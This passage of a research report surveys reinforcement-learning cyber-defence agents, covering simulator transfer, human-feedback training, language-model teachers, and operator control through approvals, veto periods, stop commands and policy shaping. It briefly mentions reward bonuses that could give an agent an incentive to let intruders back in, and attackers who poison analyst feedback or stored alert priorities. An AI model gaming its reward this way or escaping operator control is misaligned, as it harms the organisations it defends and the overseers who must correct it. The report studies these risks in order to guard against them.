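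Cheah and colleagues illustrate the virtualisation gap with a simulated truck convoy. An attacker sends false GPS positions to the lead truck, and the convoy drifts off course. In one version of the simulator, the navigation unit accepts any new position, so it recovers as soon as the defender blocks the false messages. In the more realistic version, a noise filter rejects positions too far from the current estimate. By the time the defender blocks the false messages, the estimate is so far off that the filter rejects the correct position too, and the defender also has to reset the unit. An agent trained only on the first version could block the messages but fail to reset the unit, leaving the convoy off course.

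Turn order is part of the modelling gap between a simulator and a real network. In a simulator that alternates turns, the firm's agent always gets a move after each of the intruder's, so it can safely wait for a second alert before isolating a laptop. On a real network, the intruder's script may take its next three steps while the isolation command is still running. Hicks and colleagues recommend that anyone who keeps turns for convenience test how much the trained policy depends on their order.

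The length of a step matters too, because the discount factor applies per step rather than per minute. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss counts for half as much after 69 steps, which is about 6 minutes if a step lasts 5 seconds and 34 minutes if it lasts 30 seconds. If a simulator treats a quick scan and a four-hour server restore as one step each, the agent discounts the future equally for both. R3ACE, an environment from the Alan Turing Institute, avoids this by using continuous time and separate events, but so far only for a very small problem.

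An agent can also receive too little information, rather than too much as with "magic" observations. A single bit per machine may tell it less than an analyst could read in the logs, and the agent then learns to cope without information it could have had. Hicks and colleagues advise building observations from the output of real monitoring tools.

### Transfer tests in the UK programme

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme is the largest published effort to move trained defenders out of simulators. The defence laboratory Dstl funded the four-year programme until March 2025. It used three main environments: PrimAITE, a simulator; Imaginary Yak, an emulated network; and PalisAIDE, a more realistic demonstration network.

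Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that agents trained in PrimAITE moved successfully to Imaginary Yak, and that work on the move to PalisAIDE was under way. Hicks and colleagues describe PalisAIDE as partly hardware, but the newsletter calls it a fully virtualised range on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the transfer may have been to realistic software rather than physical machines.

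The defence company QinetiQ then tested the best PrimAITE agent in PalisAIDE. Its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, from April 2025, describes a simulated military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. The evaluators measured how well users could complete four missions when the network had no attack and no defence, when it was under attack, and when the agent tried to recover from the attack. They also ran the agent with no attacker present, which directly tests whether a defender harms a healthy network.

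QinetiQ found differences in how the two environments were set up and concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. But the account contains no scores, so a reader cannot tell how much performance the agent lost when it moved between environments, or how much disruption it caused when no attacker was present. QinetiQ was independent of the teams that trained the agents, but it had supplied both environments.

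Other ARCD teams worked with physical equipment. The engineering firm BMT put trained agents on Dstl's stand-in for a warship's control system, which Frazer-Nash believes was a world first for military control systems. Dstl wrote a layer of software between the agents and the equipment to reduce the mismatch with the simulator. Another team installed an agent on a drone, and the first field trials showed that it could carry out its responses. These results show that agents can be connected to physical equipment, but they do not include rates of wrongful intervention.

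The ground-vehicle study shows that a successful connection can hide poor behaviour. In the simple simulator, the goal was 800 positions away and the time limit was 1,800 steps. Madsen and colleagues count the trained agents as successful. The agents did better than random choice, but they took between 1,587 and 1,760 steps on average. At one position per step, the vehicle was stationary for about half the run or more. Averages so close to the limit also suggest that some runs never reached the goal.

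Madsen and colleagues then connected the agents to a real vehicle of a type in use in Ukraine. They used random faults in place of attacks and gave the agents perfect information about them. The agents sent the right commands, but the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking. Its tracks responded after a delay, and the attacks and repairs came too fast for it to behave as it had in simulation. They did not measure whether the vehicle completed its mission. The jolting could be a serious harm in a vehicle meant to evacuate casualties, and the reward did not account for it.

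The Nyberg trial remains more informative about disruption because it penalised false alarms. But its agents had finished learning before the trial began, so it measured the harm caused by a finished policy rather than by exploration.

### Agents for networks that change

Even a perfect simulator goes out of date when the organisation adds a server to its network. A standard policy network takes an input of fixed length, such as the 52 bits that describe the 13 hosts in CAGE 2. That input has no place for a fourteenth host, and if two hosts swap positions in it, the policy treats each one's alerts as the other's.

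A graph neural network avoids this by applying the same calculation to every machine. In a simple version, $h_v$ is a list of numbers describing machine $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of machines connected to it. Each round updates the description:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The neural network uses the same learned weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the same fixed function $\sigma$ for every machine, so it can process 13 machines or 1,300. This doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a server with 30 neighbours produces a much larger sum than one with three, and training may not have included values that large.

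In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) designed agents that need no retraining when the network's layout or size changes. They placed copies of a single trained agent in several network segments of different shapes and sizes, and reported better defence and more efficient use of actions. To choose which machine to act on, the agents use only alerts that a real intrusion detection system would provide, which removes one source of the modelling gap.

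Other studies found similar benefits, with limits. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested agents on versions of CAGE 2 with hosts in a different order or with extra connections between subnets. Its graph-based agents did better than earlier ones without retraining. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that strategies carried over to networks of other sizes, but that results varied more as the layout became less like that of the training network. The agent in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) needed three to ten times as much training to match the best specialised agents, which is manageable in a simulator but prohibitive on a live network.

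Frazer-Nash reports that, within ARCD, agents trained on 9 nodes won 88.4 per cent of their episodes on a 50-node network, a result it calls indicative. Another team trained agents on 60 networks written by a language model and found that they could defend 20 new ones. Both results show transfer from one network to another, but an agent that transfers well could still fail when its commands start to take real time.

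A good average after a transfer can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes an agent makes. *ARENA* (2026), a proposed test architecture, therefore scores detection and response separately and reports how each changes when an agent moves to a new system. For every attack, it also runs the same background activity without an attacker, so an agent loses points if it catches more intrusions by reacting to everything. Suppose an agent detects 95 per cent of attacks on its old network and 93 per cent on a new one, but its wrongful isolations rise from 1 a day to 12. Separate scores would show that the agent still detects attacks almost as well but responds less safely.

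### Learning after deployment

Frazer-Nash notes a common assumption that a defender cannot learn once deployed, which makes it important to train it beforehand against the worst likely attackers. Freezing the policy prevents harmful exploration, but the agent becomes less suited to the network as the network changes.

A cautious builder could let a deployed agent experiment only with low-impact, reversible actions. Suppose the firm sets aside half of its monthly limit, or 5 user-hours, for learning. Each mistaken laptop isolation uses half a user-hour, so if every experiment might be a mistake, the agent can run only ten a month. Estimating how often isolation helps, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 96 trials, or nearly ten months. Live learning with acceptable disruption can therefore adjust a few settings but is far too slow to train a policy.

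Learning on a live network also gives the attacker a way to influence the agent. An intruder could set off harmless port scans for several weeks until the agent learns, correctly for every case it has seen, that port scans need no response. The intruder could then use a port scan in a real attack.

No published study appears to have measured the harm a defender caused while learning on an operational network. The closest studies used emulated networks, test equipment or policies that had already finished training, and Hammar and Stadler did not run even their finished policy on the real infrastructure. Claims that a method explores safely therefore rely on simulated damage, which depends on how well the simulator represents users.

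A firm that let a policy learn on its live network would need a long time to show that this was safe. After 30 days without a serious outage, the firm could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily risk was below about 10 per cent, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of days. Ruling out a rate of more than one serious outage a year would take about three years without any. Each update also produces a new policy, so earlier days without an outage are weaker evidence of how the new policy will behave.

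On present evidence, the agent acting on the live network should not learn while it is deployed. The firm can keep the deployed policy fixed, record its decisions and their results, and train a copy elsewhere on those records and in an updated twin. The copy should replace the old policy only after passing the same tests and a staged release. The first weeks after each replacement still carry some risk, but the firm can choose when to make the change and have the administrator on hand.

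## Training with human judgement

When the example firm's administrator reconnects a laptop that the agent isolated, the log records the judgement of someone who knows the business, which no simulator can supply. Builders can also collect such judgements before deployment. The people in the Nyberg trial handled false alarms better than the trained agents, and a hand-written reward may not capture how they did it.

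### Four kinds of input

An analyst can demonstrate the task by handling incidents while a program records each observation and action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating proficient agents. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, makes the recorded actions more probable by minimising

$$L = -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

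where $a_i$ is the analyst's action after observation $o_i$. If the analyst isolated a laptop and the policy gave that action a 20 per cent chance, the case adds 1.61 to the loss. At 80 per cent it adds only 0.22.

The agent learns this way without trying anything on a network, but it inherits the analyst's weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) warns that an agent trained on a short-sighted expert may be short-sighted too, and that errors can cascade. An agent that chooses wrongly in 2 per cent of its decisions has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through a 50-step incident without a mistake, and its first mistake may lead to a situation the analyst never faced. For example, if the firm's administrator always isolates an infected laptop within minutes, the records contain no case of an intruder on the file server. Interactive imitation learning fills such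 gaps by letting the agent act, usually in a simulator, and asking the analyst what to do in the situations the agent reaches.

Marking a single action as good or bad takes less effort. Treating these marks as evidence about which action is best is safer than adding a point to the reward for each approval, which can create an incentive to let intruders back in, just as an eviction bonus can. Suppose isolating and restoring a laptop start out equally likely to be the better response, and an analyst judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. One approval of isolation raises the probability that it is better to 80 per cent, and three independent approvals raise it to 98 per cent. Three approvals from an analyst who repeats the same mistake are much weaker evidence.

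When an analyst overrides the agent, the correction provides both a demonstration of the analyst's action and a preference for it over the agent's. For example, the administrator might isolate a laptop after the agent proposes restoring the file server. Actions that nobody corrects are harder to interpret. Nobody at the firm is watching at night, so the lack of a correction at 03:00 doesn't mean that anyone approved the action.

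### Learning a reward from comparisons

An analyst can also compare two complete responses to the same intrusion. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) sets out for this purpose, links such choices to a reward. The probability that a person prefers sequence $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\tau_2)}}$$

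where $\hat{R}$ is the total that a learned reward model gives the sequence. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P$ for the choices people made. PPO can then train the defender on the learned reward.

Suppose an alert points to an intruder on one of the firm's laptops. Response A isolates the laptop and then analyses the file server. Response B isolates the file server at once. Both stop the attack, but B also prevents 40 people from working. An untrained reward model gives A a total of −2 points and B a total of −1, so it predicts that people will choose A only 27 per cent of the time. The administrator chooses A, which produces a loss of 1.31. If training reverses the two totals, the prediction rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. If the firm asks ten people and nine choose A, the best fit puts A ahead of B by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points.

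From this comparison, the model learns only the gap between the two responses' scores, not whether both responses are bad. The comparison also doesn't show which step made the difference. The model could fit the administrator's choice by lowering the score for isolating the server or by raising the score for analysing it. Distinguishing between these requires further comparisons, ideally between responses that differ in one step.

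### Experiments with people

No published experiment seems to have used people's comparisons to train an agent to isolate or restore machines. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) say that aligning such agents with human priorities has received limited attention. The closest work is on defence games and systems that sort alerts.

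Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, had people watch network alerts and choose when to analyse, remove or restore. Each participant faced a version of one of two simulated adversaries, B-line or Meander, and B-line was harder to stop at first. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* compared people in a CAGE scenario with a cognitive model that selects actions based on similar past situations. The model's decisions resembled the participants' decisions, although it was built on a theory of how people decide and was not trained on their choices.

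In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people defended a network for 40 rounds against a learned attacker. One version of the game showed them the possible payoffs and the result of each round, and the other added estimates of how the attacker would move. Like the other two games, this one was used to study human defenders, not to train an agent. Recordings of such games could serve as demonstrations, but participants have no real users to disconnect, so they may restore machines more freely than a working analyst would.

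Analysts' decisions on alerts are easier to collect. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and can automate similar ones, such as escalating an alert or dismissing it as harmless. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes L2DHF, a system in which a classifier first gives each alert a priority. A reinforcement learning agent then either accepts the priority or passes the alert to an analyst, who confirms or changes it. The agent uses the analyst's responses to learn when to ask.

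Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on two public sets of network traffic. On one, it prioritised critical alerts 13 to 16 per cent more accurately than the baselines and passed 37 per cent fewer alerts to analysts. On the other, accuracy for critical alerts was 60 to 67 per cent higher. Every sample in both datasets has a correct label, so these gains do not show how well the agent would learn from analysts who are tired or mistaken. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), calls L2DHF the most complete example of its kind among the systems it covers. The agent decides only whether to ask for help and takes no action on the network itself.

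Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained a PPO policy on 559,792 past alerts from an Indonesian telecoms operator. They report that the 32 groups of alerts the policy ranked highest contained no harmless ones. But of the 3,027 alerts they drew from those groups for analysts to review, only 43.3 per cent were threats by the study's own labels. The first result is therefore poor evidence that the policy avoids false alarms.

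*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies preference learning to network security, but it infers attackers' preferences from logged attacks, such as valuing impact above evasion. Researchers could try the same method on logs of analysts' actions. They would have to distinguish actions that analysts chose not to take from those they lacked the time or authority to take.

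### Language models as substitute teachers

Since analysts are expensive, some researchers take advice from software instead. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, compared four ways to give a learner this advice in CAGE 2, with ten training runs for each. The teacher was another agent that had trained for 100 episodes. Adding a reward bonus for following the advice had no noticeable benefit, nor did giving the learner the advice as an extra input. A temporary mask that favoured the recommended action improved early results, as did an extra loss term that made that action more probable. With the loss term, the learner reached the teacher's level in about 20 episodes instead of 110. Ordinary PPO caught up by about episode 180.

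Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, combined the mask and the extra loss term, using a small language model trained on security text as the teacher. The model was the best of four candidates but scored only 45.5 out of 100 on questions whose answers the researchers had written by hand. Its guidance was still more useful than an untrained agent's random choices. The learner started at an average reward of about 55 instead of 25 and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, although its final performance was no better.

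In an earlier version, the teacher named one action at a time. After 80 episodes, the learner gave its most likely action a probability of 99.96 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for an agent trained alone for 10,000 episodes. A learner with such a policy rarely tries other actions, so it is slow to discover that the teacher was wrong. Using the language model's probabilities for all the actions reduced the problem.

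Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, also discard the language model after training, so it cannot slow down or mislead the deployed agent. During training, their program periodically describes situations in which an intruder has just spread, and the language model recommends a response for each machine. PPO still chooses every action and receives a bonus of at most 0.01 points for matching the advice. The smallest penalty for a compromised machine is 0.1 points, so letting an intruder in to collect the bonus would lower the total reward.

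The table shows the average score after 300,000 steps. The last column is for the best of three versions of potential-based shaping that calculated the potential from alerts.

| Challenge and attacker | With language model | PPO alone | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
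| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model's advice. Whenever the model's advice left out a newly infected machine, the program gave the full bonus for Restore. Martinez and colleagues did not test a fixed bonus for restoring such machines, which would need no language model. The timing also raises doubts, because the first query came after about 41,000 steps (at 2,048 steps per round of training), and the agent was already 36 points ahead of PPO against B-line in CAGE 1 at 50,000 steps.

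A language model can also write the reward, as in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, which aimed for a more proactive defender. The reward values then reflect the language model's interpretation of proactive defence, and a firm would still have to decide how much disruption to accept for that defence.

Replacing the analyst with a language model loses knowledge of the particular organisation. The model used as a teacher in the study by Tholl, Rivest and colleagues often put machines labelled "enterprise" ahead of the operational server, despite explicit instructions. It also favoured whichever machines came first in the prompt. The researchers fixed this by giving the machines neutral names and listing them in order of priority, so people still set the priorities. Asking the same model ten times doesn't help much, because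 the answers tend to share the same errors.

A person might be able to do this job directly. With the settings in *Ask the Expert*, a run of 300,000 steps needs about 13 queries, each covering at most 20 situations. An analyst who spent one minute on each situation could answer them all in under four and a half hours. Martinez and colleagues did not try this.

### Expert time and delayed consequences

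Feedback on live alerts takes far more time. Jalalvand and colleagues note that organisations often receive more than 10,000 alerts a day. If an agent requested feedback on 1 per cent of 10,000 alerts, an analyst would have 100 questions to answer each day. At five minutes each, that would take more than eight hours.

Active learning reduces analysts' workload by selecting which cases they label. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to an alert classifier already in use and requests labels only when certain conditions are met. It is meant for networks where real attacks are rare and even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. The same idea applies when analysts compare pairs of responses. If the reward model already gives one response a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, the analyst's answer will rarely change the model, so the program should ask about pairs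 where the prediction is less certain.

An analyst's first impression can also be wrong because some consequences appear much later. The user of a healthy laptop complains within 20 minutes if the agent isolates it, but there may be nothing to see for weeks if the agent leaves an intruder alone. Same-day feedback will therefore tend to punish disruption and reward waiting. The firm could hold back its ratings until an investigation closes, or replay both responses in a simulator and show the administrator how each one ends.

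*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a display that could support such reviews, although it reports no tests with users. The display lets non-specialists step through a finished training run and see both what the defender observed and the true state of each machine. A reviewer who looks at the true state first may condemn a sensible decision because it turned out badly, so reviewers should judge each decision from the defender's observations before seeing the true state or the outcome.

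### Analysts who disagree

Ghifiardi and Rachman also measured how much working analysts agree. Four analysts from the telecoms operator made 13,798 decisions on past alerts without seeing any model's scores. Three of them reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, of which 49.6 per cent were threats.

| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that were threats | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
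| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

Agreement between analysts was no better than chance, with an average kappa of −0.021, where 1 means perfect agreement. An agent that copied analyst A2 perfectly would escalate 344 alerts and catch 48 threats, whereas 344 alerts picked at random would include about 171 threats. More careful investigation might produce much better agreement, because the review sessions lasted only about 45 minutes, and an analyst who finished all 2,000 alerts in one session spent little more than a second on each. Pairs of analysts agreed moderately on two other sets of alerts, which the models had ranked highly.

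The Bradley-Terry model handles conflicts between analysts badly. If one analyst always prefers response A and another always prefers B, equal numbers of comparisons produce a score gap of zero, the same as if both analysts were indifferent. If the first supplies 300 comparisons and the second 100, the gap becomes $\ln 3$, or 1.1 points, in favour of A, so an analyst with more spare time has more influence on the policy.

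Further investigation can settle disagreements about facts, such as whether an intruder is present. Disagreements about priorities, such as how much downtime is acceptable to stop a possible attack, should be resolved in the specification.

### Plausible and corrupted feedback

Automatic scoring can rate a wrong response above a reasonable one. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues first scored their language models automatically, by how closely each answer resembled the correct one in meaning. In one case, the correct answer was to restore an operational machine, but a model's recommendation to allow traffic to an enterprise machine scored 0.87. In another case, a reasonable alternative to the correct answer scored only 0.76. The researchers ended up marking the answers by hand.

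People can make similar mistakes. An agent that quickly isolates the machine with the most alerts looks decisive, even if the intruder is on another machine. An analyst who sees only the same alerts as the agent will probably approve, and training will then reinforce this behaviour. In a simulator, the builder can catch this by checking a sample of approved responses against the true state of the network.

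An attacker can also corrupt the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) reviews attacks on an agent's rewards, observations and commands, and concludes that an attacker can teach an agent a harmful policy with little effort. It also describes attackers who overload human operators with fake attacks to hide the real one. Operators rushing through hundreds of fakes will respond more slowly and give worse feedback.

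A few false answers can matter when training uses comparisons. If 90 of 100 answers favour response A over response B, the learned gap between their scores is 2.2 points. An intruder with access to an analyst's account could reduce the gap to 1.4 points by reversing ten of those 90 answers.

A wrong priority could persist in L2DHF because it stores every alert that an analyst has checked and gives later alerts with matching features the same priority, without consulting the agent or the analyst again. An attacker could trigger an alert through harmless activity, wait for an analyst to mark it as low priority, and then attack in a way that produces the same features. Setting an expiry date on stored priorities or sending a random sample of matching alerts back for review would limit the damage.

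## Keeping operators in control of the deployed agent

An organisation's priorities can change faster than anyone can retrain a policy. The example firm may care most about keeping its file server running on payday, but more about secrecy the day after someone steals a password. While the agent is running, operators can hold its actions for approval, change its action probabilities, or stop the agent.

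### Degrees of control

The degrees of control differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds.

| Degree of control | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends a response for a person to carry out | Nothing happens |
| Approval before action | Prepares the action and waits for consent | Nothing happens |
| Veto period | Announces the action and carries it out after a set delay | The action goes ahead |
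| Autonomy within limits | Acts at once, within its mask, budget or shield | The action has already happened |

Overnight, when nobody at the firm answers, an agent with a five-minute veto period is fully autonomous, but acts five minutes later. Any of these arrangements can also include a stop command.

One agent can work under a different degree of control for each class of action. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations.

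### Approval delay and attacker speed

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells automated defence, reports in its *Global Threat Report* that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first machine to others. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

Suppose the firm's monitoring raises an alert five minutes after a break-in, and the agent needs one minute to isolate a machine. The administrator takes 10 minutes to answer and another five to isolate the machine by hand. If the time before intruders spread follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, the share of intruders that have spread after $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/29}$.

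| Degree of control | Response complete after | Intruders that have already spread |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy within limits | 6 minutes | 19% |
| Five-minute veto period | 11 minutes | 32% |
| Approval, daytime | 16 minutes | 42% |
| Advice only, daytime | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Approval, alert at 02:00 | 6 hours | Nearly all |

None of these would have stopped the four-minute theft, because the alert itself came too late. Faster detection would help in every row.

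Requiring an operator's approval during the day lets about 24 more intruders in every 100 spread than letting the agent act alone. If each of those extra intruders encrypted the file server, at a loss of 960 user-hours, waiting for approval would lose an average of about 228 user-hours per real intrusion. Isolating the file server by mistake loses 20 user-hours, so requiring approval for that action is better only if fewer than about 8 per cent of alerts are real. For isolating a laptop, where a mistake loses half a user-hour, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent. If one alert in 50 is real, the firm should require approval for isolating the server but let the agent isolate laptops by itself.

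This calculation assumes that the administrator recognises every false alarm and that the agent can cope with waiting. A builder can prepare the agent in the simulator by delaying gated actions for as long as staff actually take to respond, and by refusing some of them.

### Approval modes in deployed products

Commercial vendors document similar choices, although their descriptions are not evidence of safety. As of June 2024, Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation for Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting individual machines. The version for smaller businesses uses full automation by default. Customers of the main product can instead approve some or all actions themselves, but Microsoft warns that malware may spread while an action awaits approval.

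Darktrace lets customers restrict automated response to certain times, devices or events. It also offers a "Human Confirmation" mode, and says many organisations switch from this mode to full autonomy within weeks. Darktrace's *Stop the clock: how autonomous response contains cyber threats in seconds* describes an intrusion in which the product was in this mode and lacked the security team's approval to act.

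A few weeks of approvals are weak evidence of how often an agent is wrong. If the firm's administrator approves 20 proposals in three weeks and rejects none, the true rate of wrong proposals could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit assumes that the administrator examined each proposal.

D3 Security sells a system with four modes, from fixed rules to full autonomy, which customers set separately for each class of alert. Triage Warden, a less established tool, has a simple form of veto period. A configuration in its *Policies Guide* approves low-level requests automatically after five minutes, but requires a higher level of approval to isolate a machine. It also allows at most ten actions per incident and five disabled accounts an hour, which would limit the damage if nobody were watching.

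### Stopping the agent

The stop command that CSET and others ask for has to cancel queued actions as well as block the agent's next decision. Microsoft's product, for example, can queue an action for a machine that is switched off and run it as soon as the machine is back online. If an operator stopped an agent on Friday without emptying such a queue, a queued action could still reimage a laptop on Monday.

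The builder also has to decide what happens to work in progress when the administrator stops the agent. Interrupting a Restore may leave the machine unusable. Reconnecting every isolated machine would correct false alarms but would also let intruders back in. A cautious stop command would cancel queued actions, let running Restores finish and keep isolated machines isolated. It would also list those machines so that the administrator can reverse mistakes one at a time. Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a history page where staff can see automatic actions and undo them.

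An intruder with the administrator's password could also use the stop command to switch off the defence. Each use should therefore notify someone else, such as the firm's director, through a channel that the administrator's account does not control.

### Changing priorities without retraining

Policy shaping gives operators finer control than stopping the agent. In October 2026, Mujtaba and colleagues at the software company Kitware published a test of it in a modified version of CAGE 2 that adds three critical servers to the network. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three.

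The operator chooses one of these properties, and the program mixes two policies:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is a policy trained with PPO, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The second policy, $\pi_{\text{align}}$, needs no training. It scores how much each action would protect the chosen property, measures the distance $d$ between that score and the best attainable one, and gives the action a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$.

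Suppose the trained policy restores the database server with a probability of 2 per cent and the confidentiality policy does so with a probability of 80 per cent. If an operator sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, the mixture restores it with a probability of 41 per cent. Mixing the policies this way is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide which one chooses the action, so the agent does not weigh both aims in each decision.

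The adaptive version sets $\alpha$ by a rule instead of a coin flip. The value is 1 whenever the agent observes an attack's impact on a server that matters to the chosen property, and 0 otherwise.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, with 3 to 12 critical servers. For each size they trained five PPO agents and ran 100 test episodes. They also trained agents with a reward-shaping bonus for actions that protect the chosen property. The table shows results for confidentiality against an attacker that targets the critical servers. The alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action favouring that property. Damage is a weighted measure of harm to all the critical servers.

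| Defender | Alignment, 16 hosts | Reward, 16 hosts | Damage, 16 hosts | Alignment, 61 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts | Damage, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| PPO alone | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Half-and-half mix | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Full mix ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
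| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
| Reward shaping, largest bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |

Averaged over the three properties, the alignment score for reward shaping fell from 0.91 on the smallest network to 0.83 with 31 hosts, 0.45 with 46 and 0.09 with 61. Full mixing stayed at about 1.0 at every size. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that an agent trained for a priority will not necessarily follow it once deployed, and that the adaptive version offers a practical balance.

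### What the alignment score measures

The alignment score mostly reflects $\alpha$. PPO alone scored zero because its reward left out the critical servers, while $\pi_{\text{align}}$ almost always chose favoured actions. An equal mix of the two therefore had to score about 0.5 on a network of any size. By the same reasoning, the adaptive agent's score of 0.52 means that it used $\pi_{\text{align}}$, and so was responding to an attacked server, in about half of all steps.

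The score counts the actions an agent chooses, not how well they work. On the smallest network, moving from the half-and-half mix to the full mix nearly doubled the score but only reduced damage from 0.29 to 0.27. The reward fell below that of an agent that only monitors.

It also makes the collapse of reward shaping look worse than it was. On the largest network, the agent trained for confidentiality scored only 0.06, but it kept damage to 0.35, close to the full mix's 0.31, and earned a much better reward. The agent trained for availability did collapse, with damage of 0.61, the same as for PPO alone. Mujtaba and colleagues used the same learning settings for the shaped agents as for ordinary PPO and tried no bonus weight above 3, so better tuning might have helped.

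The adaptive version has little advantage in alignment over a fixed half-and-half mix. On the smallest network, the paper gives scores of about 0.52 for the adaptive version and 0.51 for the fixed mix, but its detailed results for confidentiality are 0.52 and 0.53. A better argument for switching is that it loses little reward when the critical servers are safe. Against an attacker that ignored those servers, the adaptive agent for confidentiality earned −731, compared with −729 for PPO alone and −804 for the fixed mix.

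Switching can protect the critical servers but still leave the rest of the network badly exposed. On the largest network, with availability as the priority, the adaptive agent cut damage to the critical servers to 0.08 but scored −17,074 overall, compared with −9,248 for monitoring alone. The full mix scored −47,764, or about −96 a step. The published reward formula cannot go below about −72 a step, even if the intruder holds all 61 machines and each one counts as a server, so the code must count some losses differently.

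Because the rule requires visible damage before the agent acts, the attacker always damages a critical server first. An agent that reacted to early signs of an intrusion could act sooner but would also respond to more false alarms. An attacker might also fake damage to the database server to keep the agent away from other machines, a tactic the study did not test.

No operators took part in the study. Mujtaba and colleagues decided in advance which servers mattered to each property and how much, so the results do not show whether operators would choose sensible priorities during an attack. The label "availability" could also mislead operators, because the scoring counts restoring a compromised server as protecting availability even though Restore interrupts the service. The study does not report how many Restores each agent made.

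Policy shaping also cannot replace a mask. If the trained policy gives a forbidden action a 60 per cent chance and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ gives it none, an equal mix of the two still gives it a 30 per cent chance, so the program should apply the mask after mixing the policies.

### Whether people catch the agent's mistakes

An approval gate helps only if people reject bad proposals. The most detailed field evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study at a university's security centre. Six experienced analysts used the study's language-model agent on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The agent looks up logs and drafts reports but cannot change any system.

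The analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91 per cent of their final reports, but accepted its verdict in only 67 per cent. They deleted its recommended action in 34 tickets, all among the 70 that the agent had not judged benign. In two of the 34, somebody had already taken the action. An agent with permission to act might have carried out most of the other 32.

Local knowledge explains some of the difference. The agent repeatedly labelled one type of encrypted tunnel suspicious. Analysts closed 15 such alerts as benign because they knew that students at the university often set up these tunnels, information that none of the agent's tools could provide.

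The analysts never added an action that the agent had not recommended. Approval may therefore reduce unnecessary disruption without catching attacks the agent misses, because the approver has nothing to review when the agent proposes no action. Banstola and colleagues had no independent check of whether the analysts or the agent was right. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, so the rate at which they overruled it may not apply to other alerts.

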